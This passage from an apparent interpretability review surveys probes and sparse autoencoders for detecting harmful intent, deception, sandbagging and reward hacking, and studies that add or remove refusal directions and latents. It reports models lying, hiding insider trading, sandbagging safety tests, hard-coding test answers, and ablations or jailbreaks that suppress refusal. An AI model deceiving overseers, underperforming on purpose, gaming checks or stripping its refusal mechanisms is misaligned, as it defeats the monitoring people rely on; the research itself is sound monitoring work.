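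Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025). They expected a probe with few latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in about 4,000 prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make the model comply. Others set a harmless task on harmful text, such as counting its words. The final test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

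The linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which draws on every active latent. It too did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so using too few latents can't be the whole problem. Some of the information that identifies harmful intent must lie in the reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe blends many concepts, or that it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. In the first case, harmful intent would be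 additive but not sparse.

Similar results appear on other datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with standard probes on 113 classification tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. For each task they chose the method with the best validation score, first from five standard methods and then from a set that also included SAE probes. SAE probes were chosen on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no average advantage when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled, and they often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call these results substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

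In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 512,000 latents. Their SAE probes generally worked best when they could choose from the 1,000 most informative latents, which is a small fraction of the dictionary but many more than a few features.

Goodfire, an interpretability company that built SAE probes to detect personal data for Rakuten, replied that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use well-defined tasks, good labels and test data much like the training data. This is a fair criticism of many of the 113 tasks, but Smith and colleagues deliberately used test prompts unlike the training data, and the SAE probes fell behind on those. Goodfire's own probes detect personal data, so they don't overturn the result for harmful intent.

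### What a small gap can and cannot show

Later work confirms that a weighted sum detects harmful intent well. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found directions in 12 small models using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model. The directions had an average AUROC of 0.982, but with the cutoff set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, they detected 80% of harmful ones. A simpler way of fitting the direction had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but detected only 71% at the same false-alarm rate. Methods with similar AUROCs can therefore have very different detection rates at the cutoffs a real monitor would use. Oldfield and colleagues report F1 at a fixed cutoff, so interaction terms could help more under a strict limit on false alarms than their table suggests.

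Even if interaction terms don't improve a linear probe, the model may still compute harmfulness from interactions between features. An earlier layer might combine "bleach" and "ammonia" and write the result into the residual stream as one direction, which a linear probe could read without interaction terms.

Interaction terms can also add nothing to a linear probe even before the model has combined any features. If an activation stores "weapon" and "asks for instructions" separately, a linear probe with a cutoff can still detect when both are present. Lee and Kondor observed this in two Pythia models, where a linear classifier was enough to detect two-way and three-way ANDs at every layer they tested. Much of what makes a request harmful may be a combination of this kind, and probes are poorly suited to finding such interactions.

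Punctuation and vocabulary can also make harmful prompts easier to detect. In one standard collection, nearly all the harmful prompts ended with a full stop and most of the harmless ones didn't, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training. Lee and Kondor trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs, without any model activations. It detected jailbreaks in ToxicChat with an AUROC of 0.98, and every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of 50 telltale words. For toxicity it scored 0.90, but this fell to 0.71 when the toxic and harmless prompts had similar vocabulary. If a sum over words nearly solves a task, a small performance gap between probes may reflect the prompts more than the model.

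A probe may also find a direction the model doesn't use. Llorente-Saguer compared two directions from the same layer, one fitted to each activation value's maximum across the prompt's tokens and the other to the activations at the last token before the reply. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each detected harm well when applied to the other kind of activation. He concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the procedure, not a unique feature of the model's computation. His probes also worked almost as well on models whose refusal direction others had removed from the weights, so harmful intent remained readable even without its usual path to refusal.

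A nonlinear probe's success doesn't by itself show that features interact. In three Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's linear probes fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while a probe based on angles stayed above 0.95. The angle ignores an activation's length, so the second probe may do better only because it removes differences in length. The opposite mistake is to infer linearity from a nonlinear probe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that safety information in Llama-3.1-8B is linearly separable, but it uses probes with 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one of that model's activations has about 4,000. The larger probes' F1 scores of 83% to 99% show that the information is present, but probes of that size could have detected it by combining features nonlinearly.

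Comparing layers would give more information about the model's computation. If a probe needed products to detect a label at an early layer but only a weighted sum at a later one, the model probably combined the features between those layers. The label would have to resemble XOR, since a weighted sum is enough to detect an AND at either layer. Oldfield and colleagues' sweep of Llama-3.2-3B shows no such change for harmful prompts, as the polynomial probe led the linear one on the validation set by 2.0 points at layer 8 and 2.4 at layer 24.

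## Detecting deception and reward hacking: one direction or many

Researchers can label a request as harmful from its text, but to label a statement as a lie they also need to know what the model knows. For example, "I don't know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Deception also implies an aim, such as hiding something from the user, so a model that writes false dialogue for a villain isn't deceiving anyone.

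Much recent work on deception does not consider the model's aim. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation has already established the fact, the model gives a different answer once they remove the pressure to lie, or the model must have learned the fact in training.

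Even without the aim, a lie is a combination on its face. Let b be 1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it believes the opposite, and let s be 1 if it asserts the claim and −1 if it asserts the opposite. The model lies when the two differ, so

lie = ½ − ½bs.

This is XOR, which no weighted sum of b and s can reproduce, even with a cutoff. A linear probe can detect lies of every kind only if the model has already compared belief with statement and stored the result along some direction. But if the model denies knowing the answer in every reply in a test, s never changes, and the probe only has to detect whether the model knows the answer. Success on one kind of lie is therefore weak evidence for a general "lie" direction.

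### The first strategic-deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One training set paired the same simple facts with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another used role-playing scenarios in which a lie would help the model. They tested the probes on a model that hides insider trading and on one that deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). The AUROC exceeded 0.96, according to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Logistic regression on raw activations did best in a comparison that included probes on SAE latents, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

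Later tests found many false alarms on fiction and role-play, which weakened these results as evidence for one deception direction. Natarajan and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B play a Boeing spokesperson answering a customer's question about known software faults. A probe trained with the original instructions flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest the probe may react when a model departs from what its role calls for, whether or not its statement is false.

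Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested them on ten datasets. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Picking them after seeing the scores exaggerates this gain, though probably not by much. When the researchers picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The 16 probes' scores fell into only four clusters, so the model apparently has fewer distinct deception signals than the 16 kinds tested.

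In their study, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes. This figure doesn't measure how much of a model's deceptive behavior comes from adding up the effects of separate features.

### Lies that probes rank backwards

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on standard honesty data plus 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They tested the probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies that open models told under various pressures. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. The last two columns show linear probes that were trained and tested on the same kind of lie and that read the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

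| Kind of lie | General training, 20% depth | General training, 66% depth | Same-kind training, 20% depth | Same-kind training, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity in a game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers under harm pressure | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

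Neither of the two layers, and no type of training lie, was best for detecting every kind of lie. At the shallower layer, training on exaggerations worked best for the identity game, fabrications for wrong answers, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. Training on a mixture of all three was never best. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so the finer rankings may be noise. A quadratic probe averaged 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the linear one, so including products of activation values didn't fix the poor transfer.

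The scores near 0.13 are far below chance, so the probes systematically ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of a direct fabrication, which would mean that context can reverse a feature's meaning.

The probes may instead be responding to the wording of denials. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the same kind of data for Llama-3.3-70B, where 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Classifying replies only by whether they are denials gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. For random directions in the model's middle layer, the central 95% of scores extended up to 0.926. A random direction is equally likely to point the opposite way, so scores as low as about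 0.07 are also unremarkable. A probe trained on the standard honesty data scored 0.109 at one layer and 0.936 at another. A slight positive or negative correlation with the wording of denials could explain both scores, and probably the low ones in the table, although those come from another model.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested two types of direction:

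- A persona direction is the average activation while the model plays deceptive roles minus the average while it plays honest ones.
- A knowledge direction is the average activation on questions the model can answer minus the average on questions nobody can answer, with the same scripted denial after each.

Three persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, which scored up to 0.733. The knowledge direction scored 0.793. It also beat random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The knowledge direction's advantage fits the formula for a lie, because only b varies when every reply is the same. However, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions.

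Al Zami and colleagues built a general detector by adding the persona and knowledge scores with equal weights. On Llama, the sum averaged 0.906 over five datasets, no clear improvement on the persona direction's 0.899. They didn't test whether multiplying the scores would help. It might not, because a false denial requires both denying knowledge and knowing the answer, and a weighted sum with a cutoff can detect when both conditions hold.

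A probe can also seem to transfer better than it does when the lies in its training and test sets share similar wording. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than lying.

### How many dimensions transfer needs

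A probe can fail on a new kind of lie because the activations lack a usable signal or because the probe learned the wrong signal from its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, distinguished these two causes in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear probe on 231 role-play responses and tested it on three other kinds of deception. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied earlier insider trading, 0.706 when it wrote a report hiding the trading, and 0.606 when it sandbagged.

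They then rewrote the activations in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. Probes trained on each test's own kind of deception scored 0.87 to 0.95 using the first 100 components, so these components contained information about each kind. Next, they searched for small sets of components that would help the role-play probe transfer. They chose the components using labels from the test dataset, but still set the probe's weights using the role-play data. Using about 15 components raised the probe's score to 0.929 on false reports, and using about 14 raised it to 0.832 on sandbagging.

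A weighted sum that transfers does exist, but training on the original probe's data doesn't select it. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full activation. Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to describe each component and rate how well it would generalize. For false reports, the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the one found by search. For sandbagging, they closed only 25%. One useful component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details.

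The components that helped differed for each kind of lie. The two insider-trading tests had none in common, although sandbagging shared a few with each. This suggests several signals instead of one, but a search among 100 components can also find different substitutes for the same signal.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five types of truth, such as definitions, logic or ethics, worked well on the others. They did little better than chance, with AUROCs around 0.55, on two kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, an instruction to pretend to be dishonest reversed the labels, so a true statement counted as the lie. But a single linear probe trained on all these kinds together did about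 as well on each as the best specialized probe.

That success doesn't require a single deception feature. Suppose lies of one kind shift the activation along a direction u, and lies of another kind along a perpendicular direction v. A probe that reads only u performs at chance on the second kind. A probe that reads u + v detects both, even though the two kinds share no "lie" feature. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a sum.

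Removing information in stages revealed both general and specific directions for detecting lies. Five perpendicular general directions each classified every kind of lie well. After these were projected out, the directions found in the remaining information still classified individual kinds of lie but were near chance on the others. In an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the specific directions made the model favor correct answers more strongly, while the general direction tested had the opposite effect. The changes were small, about 0.05 and −0.07 in log-probability, and the test used only factual questions.

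Ying and colleagues could also predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a similarity between two probes' directions, a and b:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If b is a nearly perfect detector for those data, its scores almost reproduce the labels, and any probe that correlates with them must do well. Al Zami and colleagues raise a similar caution. The formula is a good explanation of why ordinary angles between probes mislead, but it isn't independent evidence about how a model represents lies.

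Attempts to find a better small set of dimensions have had mixed results. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found that probes restricted to the main differences between role-played personas transferred better than probes on raw activations in small Llama models. Al Zami and colleagues found the opposite in the 70B model, where probes on three such dimensions scored 0.639, compared with 0.732 for probes on raw activations.

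### More data and more flexible probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained probes on a varied set of 163,016 transcripts they collected from 28 sources, half of which contain a lie. Most of the lies contradict something earlier in the same conversation, but the probes also detected lies that can't be identified from the text alone. On false answers about Chinese politics, every probe design they tried, including a linear one, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all models except the smallest.

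They compared four probe designs on agents that secretly pursued a second task. Two read one token at a time and averaged over layers, one with linear probes and the other with small neural networks. The other two combined information from many tokens and layers. On most of the larger models, all four scored within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89, the small networks 0.94 and the two broader designs 0.98. Letting the probes combine the values of a single activation nonlinearly closed more than half of the gap between the linear probes and the broader designs. This is the clearest sign in this work that a linear probe can miss information, but it comes from one model.

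In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their most flexible probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the model's denials to free users. They suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users, so those denials would not be lies. If so, the user's tier and the hidden goal have already interacted by the point where the probe reads the model's activations.

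### The latents a probe reads and the latents that matter

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might isolate the relevant signals. To test this, Moustafa and colleagues trained the same seven probes on raw activations of Gemma-2-27B and on its SAE latents. The table shows the average AUROC of all seven probes and the AUROC of the probe trained on the kind of lie being tested.

| Kind of lie | Average, raw | Average, latents | Same-kind training, raw | Same-kind training, latents |
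|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| User's gender | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers under harm pressure | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The two are nearly equal, but this is weak evidence where both are near chance. The AUROCs give little support to Moustafa and colleagues' claim that harm pressure was the setting where latents helped some probes. The largest gain on wrong answers was 0.01, and all seven probes did worse on denials of hazardous knowledge. The same-kind columns are more informative. They show that the 131,072 latents together preserve most of the signal, but not whether a few would be enough.

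A model can preserve a signal without using it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took a probe direction that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction aligns with the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in the latent shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 latents in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

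They then removed groups of latents and counted how many answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score, given how active they are | 17.6% |
| 16 latents near the top of both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents best aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 latents to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% |
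| 16 random latents | about 1% |

The title overstates the gap between decoding and causing. Sixteen latents chosen using the probe's own score changed almost as many answers as the whole direction did. Choosing latents by alignment alone failed because a well-aligned latent may rarely be active. But these latents don't simply turn lying on or off. In one run of 800 statements, removing the latents near the top of both lists made the model more inclined to say "False" but not more honest. The removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

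The share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 latents removed, then fell to 10% with 126 removed. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this drop to low-ranked latents that push toward the opposite answer. A sum of positive and negative contributions would produce this pattern, but interactions among latents could too. They didn't remove the latents one at a time and add up the effects, which would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

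Labels on latents can mislead as well. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), adjusting latents labeled as deception did not prevent models from lying strategically in a game. The labels may have been wrong, or the lying may have come from computations spread over many features, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Reward hacking

A model reward-hacks when it satisfies the check on its work without doing the task, for example by hard-coding the answers to visible tests. Like lying, this seems to combine two things, that the solution is wrong and that it will pass the check. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) fits a separate direction to each of three parts of reward hacking: the model's judgment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of the reward, and its reasoning about exploits.

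Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) instead presents a single direction, computed as the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the agent's reasoning misses.

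The direction transfers from toy code to long agent runs, which is good evidence that the models represent gaming a metric in a fairly general way. But the internet texts that most activate it include passages about Goodhart's law and about computers built to do well on speed tests. So the direction responds to the topic of cheating, even when the model isn't cheating. A monitor based on it may still work well if models seldom represent cheating without attempting it.

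Finding this signal in an SAE can be difficult. In a side test on Qwen3-8B, Tiwari and colleagues examined another team's linear probe for hard-coded solutions. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing latents therefore barely affected the probe's predictions on the original activations. The percentages sum to 100% because the probe is linear, so they don't show that the hacking behavior is additive. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) avoids part of this problem by training SAEs on activations from a model fine-tuned to hack and from a control version. But its classifiers could be detecting the fine-tuned model rather than the hacking.

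Detection may also be easy for uninteresting reasons. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, probes detected almost perfectly when a small model exploited a planted loophole, but simple checks of its output worked just as well.

### Several mechanisms or one that depends on context

Poor transfer has two broad explanations. A model may have several mechanisms for lying, each with its own direction and additive effect, so a probe for one doesn't detect another. Or it may have one mechanism in which a feature's effect depends on context, so the same direction makes lying more likely in one setting and honesty more likely in another.

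The probing results mostly favor several mechanisms. Linear probes usually detect the kind of lie they were trained on, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets. A pooled linear probe detects many kinds at once, and Yoo and Skapars needed only 8 to 15 components for each. If context reversed one shared direction and the model stored nothing else, the pooled probe would have failed. But these results show only what a model has stored by the probed layer. Earlier layers may have multiplied belief by statement and written the result along several directions. The quadratic probe's failure doesn't rule out context dependence either, because its training data contained too few contexts to learn from.

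An intervention could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would take a direction shown to cause one kind of lie, such as false denials, and add it at its normal strength in both a neutral conversation and one that invites sycophancy. In each conversation, they would measure how much adding the direction changes the log-odds of the false answer. If the mechanisms are separate and additive, the direction should raise the log-odds by about the same amount in both. If its effect depends on context, the changes should differ. The strongest evidence for this would be a reversal, where the direction raises the log-odds in one conversation and lowers them in the other, because measuring on a different scale could not remove it.

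Existing studies have tested only parts of this design. Ying and colleagues steered the model only on factual questions. Al Zami and colleagues added a persona direction in 27 role-play scenarios and reduced the disclosure of an unwelcome fact from 48% to 20%. In an earlier run on benchmark questions, they found no effect beyond that of random directions, but they had scaled the intervention differently, so the different results don't show that context mattered.

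The percentages in these studies describe variance among probes, changed answers or a probe's margin. None of the studies measures how much of the variation in deceptive behavior itself is additive. An experiment to measure this directly would vary the model's knowledge, its instructions and its incentive to lie in every combination, record the log-odds of the false answer each time, and calculate how much of the variance the three separate effects explain.

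## Switching refusal features on and off

Probes show what information a model's activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. To find out which features cause refusal, researchers change the activations and see whether the model still refuses. They can add a direction or strengthen a latent (steering), or remove either (ablation).

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known and simplest result of this kind. The study covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each model's activations that affected refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that such information could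 be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their evidence that it is sufficient is strong, but their own figures qualify the claim that it is necessary. After removing the direction from Llama-2 7B, they gave the model 159 harmful requests. It complied with 80% of them without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 23% under its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 63% and 4%. The direction was absent in both conditions, so something else in the activations must have carried the system prompt's effect. In Qwen 7B the system prompt made little difference, and further tests suggested that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the contrast between the two model families. Refusal in Llama-2 therefore has at least two sources, but their effects could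 simply add together, so the finding doesn't show that they interact.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions with the same two effects and found whole families of them, which they describe as cones. A cone consists of all the mixtures

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. Every mixture should make refusal more likely when researchers add it and less likely when they remove it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in each cone lost much of their effect. Within the Qwen family, this decline was slower in larger models.

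A cone of refusal directions could still come from a single refusal feature. Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score along one direction w, and harmful requests shift the activation along w. Any direction that partly overlaps with w will then have some effect. If w is equally close to n perpendicular directions, adding one of them gives 1/√n of the push that w would give, and removing one takes away 1/n of the score. Both effects shrink as n grows, which would explain why higher-dimensional cones contain weaker directions. Several directions could also each seem necessary, because losing part of the score may be enough to bring it below the cutoff for refusing.

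The toy case leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers, which matter in practice. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the model's expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to this standard and still influenced refusal. The researchers also found text inputs that weakened one of them, so that direction isn't just a by-product of editing activations.

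When Wollschläger and colleagues removed several of these directions together from Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with the number removed, though with diminishing returns after four. They take this as evidence of distinct mechanisms. The result is good evidence that refusal has several inputs, but it doesn't show that their effects add. Testing that would require comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, preferably in log-odds. They also acknowledge that they optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

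### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. They may lack an ability, such as playing music, or necessary information that the user left out. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, four concern missing abilities or information, and one is the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

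In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When Joad and colleagues re-estimated the same direction from different prompts, the similarity between estimates was usually at least 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between directions.

These cosines are weak evidence for or against a shared refusal feature. Each direction runs from the average activation on benign prompts to the average on one kind of refused prompt, and ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt are as far from each other as each is from the benign average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5. A typical value of 0.5 could therefore reflect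 only these equal distances.

Steering provides better evidence that the 11 kinds of refusal have something in common. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. Strengthening any of the 11 directions in Gemma increased refusals in both halves. At the highest strength, every direction made the model refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the benign ones, so the close agreement between directions at that strength means little. At a moderate strength, the model refused 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts and 38% to 82% of the benign ones, depending on the direction.

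Most of that spread seems to reflect differences in how strongly each direction must be applied. Six of the directions reach a benign refusal rate of 65% to 71% at some strength, and at that strength each refuses 95% to 100% of the harmful prompts. The trade-off is therefore similar for these directions, as Joad and colleagues conclude, although harmful refusal rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences.

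The directions differ more in the kind of refusal they produce. When the model was asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it couldn't understand the question. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it reply that an AI isn't capable of stealing. In Gemma, three of the four directions unrelated to safety produced refusals that cited the model's limitations in 92% to 100% of cases. This pattern was weaker in other models, and in Llama and Qwen the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

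Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding one, because extra strength can't make up for a poorly matched direction. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the four categories about missing abilities or information. The same paper also tested refused prompts of all 11 kinds, about 65% of them related to safety or content policy. Removing the safety direction changed the outcome on only 2% of these prompts in Gemma, 13% in Qwen and 14% in Llama, while removing a direction that combined all 11 kinds changed it on 70% to 87%. Both tests suggest that refusal has several components, but their results are hard to reconcile on how much safety refusal depends on the safety direction.

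### A shared core and specialized latents

Joad and colleagues explain the similar trade-offs and different styles with SAE latents. For each kind of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 latents appeared on all 11 lists. They call these the shared core. The remaining latents on each list tend to go with a style, such as a short "I don't understand", or with a subject, such as legal disclaimers. On this reading,

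direction for one kind of refusal ≈ shared core + latents for that kind.

In this additive account of refusal, steering along any of the directions adds the core latents, which make the model refuse, and some specialized latents, which influence the wording.

The overlap probably makes the core look larger than it is. SAEs like these usually activate fewer than 200 latents on a token, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish refused prompts from benign ones. These latents could appear on every list even if they are unrelated to refusal. A steering test provides stronger evidence for a shared core. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of only ten top latents for each kind, and steering with these averages again increased refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. Randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

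The meaning of the shared latents is less clear. GPT-4 labeled one of them "Malware and doxxing requests" when given examples about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when given requests the model couldn't carry out. The latent may represent something more general than either label, or respond to different things in different contexts.

A refusal direction may also control only how a reply opens, not whether the model sticks to the refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that a model can't answer correctly. In Qwen3-1.7B, he found three directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, that each turned most confident wrong answers into replies that began like a refusal. Only about a third of these replies ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Making the model start with the same opening words, without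 changing its activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time.

Kazei's refusals concern missing knowledge rather than harm, and the result depends on the model and the strength of steering. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the openings became full refusals under strong steering, but 30% to 40% did under weaker steering. Still, some studies of safety refusal use the probability of the first word, often "I", as a stand-in for refusal when they select latents, so they could be choosing ones that affect only the opening.

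### From recognizing harm to refusing

Joad and colleagues examined the latents at the token just before the reply, when the model's response is largely determined. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what activates refusal latents. For each of seven categories of harm, they selected 20 latents that influence refusal. Seven latents in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B were selected for every category. The others were selected for only some categories and seemed to represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs.

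The shared latents had more influence on refusal than the specific ones, even within a category. Suppressing the specific latents reduced the activity of the shared ones by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many random latents reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Yeo and colleagues conclude that latents for particular harms activate a common group of refusal latents, which then lead the model to refuse.

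This fits the version of the sparse-feature hypothesis in which a model combines features early and ends up with a few that drive the behavior. However, Yeo and colleagues limited each list to 20 latents, which they acknowledge may have left out others that matter. The shared group is therefore small partly because of this limit.

They also compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions. When the model complied with the disguised request, its refusal latents were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than on the plain version. When it refused, they were only 18% and 10% less active. In Llama, the activity of the harm latents fell by just 10% even when the model complied, so the model apparently still represented the harm but did not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern under jailbreaks, according to *Minionese* (2026).

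The refusal latents are better at indicating what the model will do, while the full activation retains more information about whether the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues trained a classifier on each, and report that the one trained on the refusal latents did better when the test included disguised harmful prompts, with an accuracy of 0.86 against 0.68 in Gemma and 0.75 against 0.51 in Llama. But they used only disguised prompts that the model had answered, and counted "harmless" as the correct label for them. In Llama, the classifier on the full activation scored 0.03 on these prompts because it labeled 97% of them harmful, as a safety monitor should.

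### Latents that take over from others

Prakash and colleagues, who argue that refusal depends on interactions, found the clearest evidence of redundancy. Using 861 harmful requests, they looked for sets of latents whose removal would make a model comply. Removing the latents they selected changed the outcome on 33% of the requests in Gemma-2-2B and 70% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active latents changed it on five requests in Gemma and none in Llama.

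Of the selected latents, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the requests where they seemed to matter. Removing an inactive latent should have no effect, but when Prakash and colleagues removed only the other selected latents, the number of requests with a changed outcome fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. Their explanation is that the inactive latents become active when the others are removed, and keep the refusal going.

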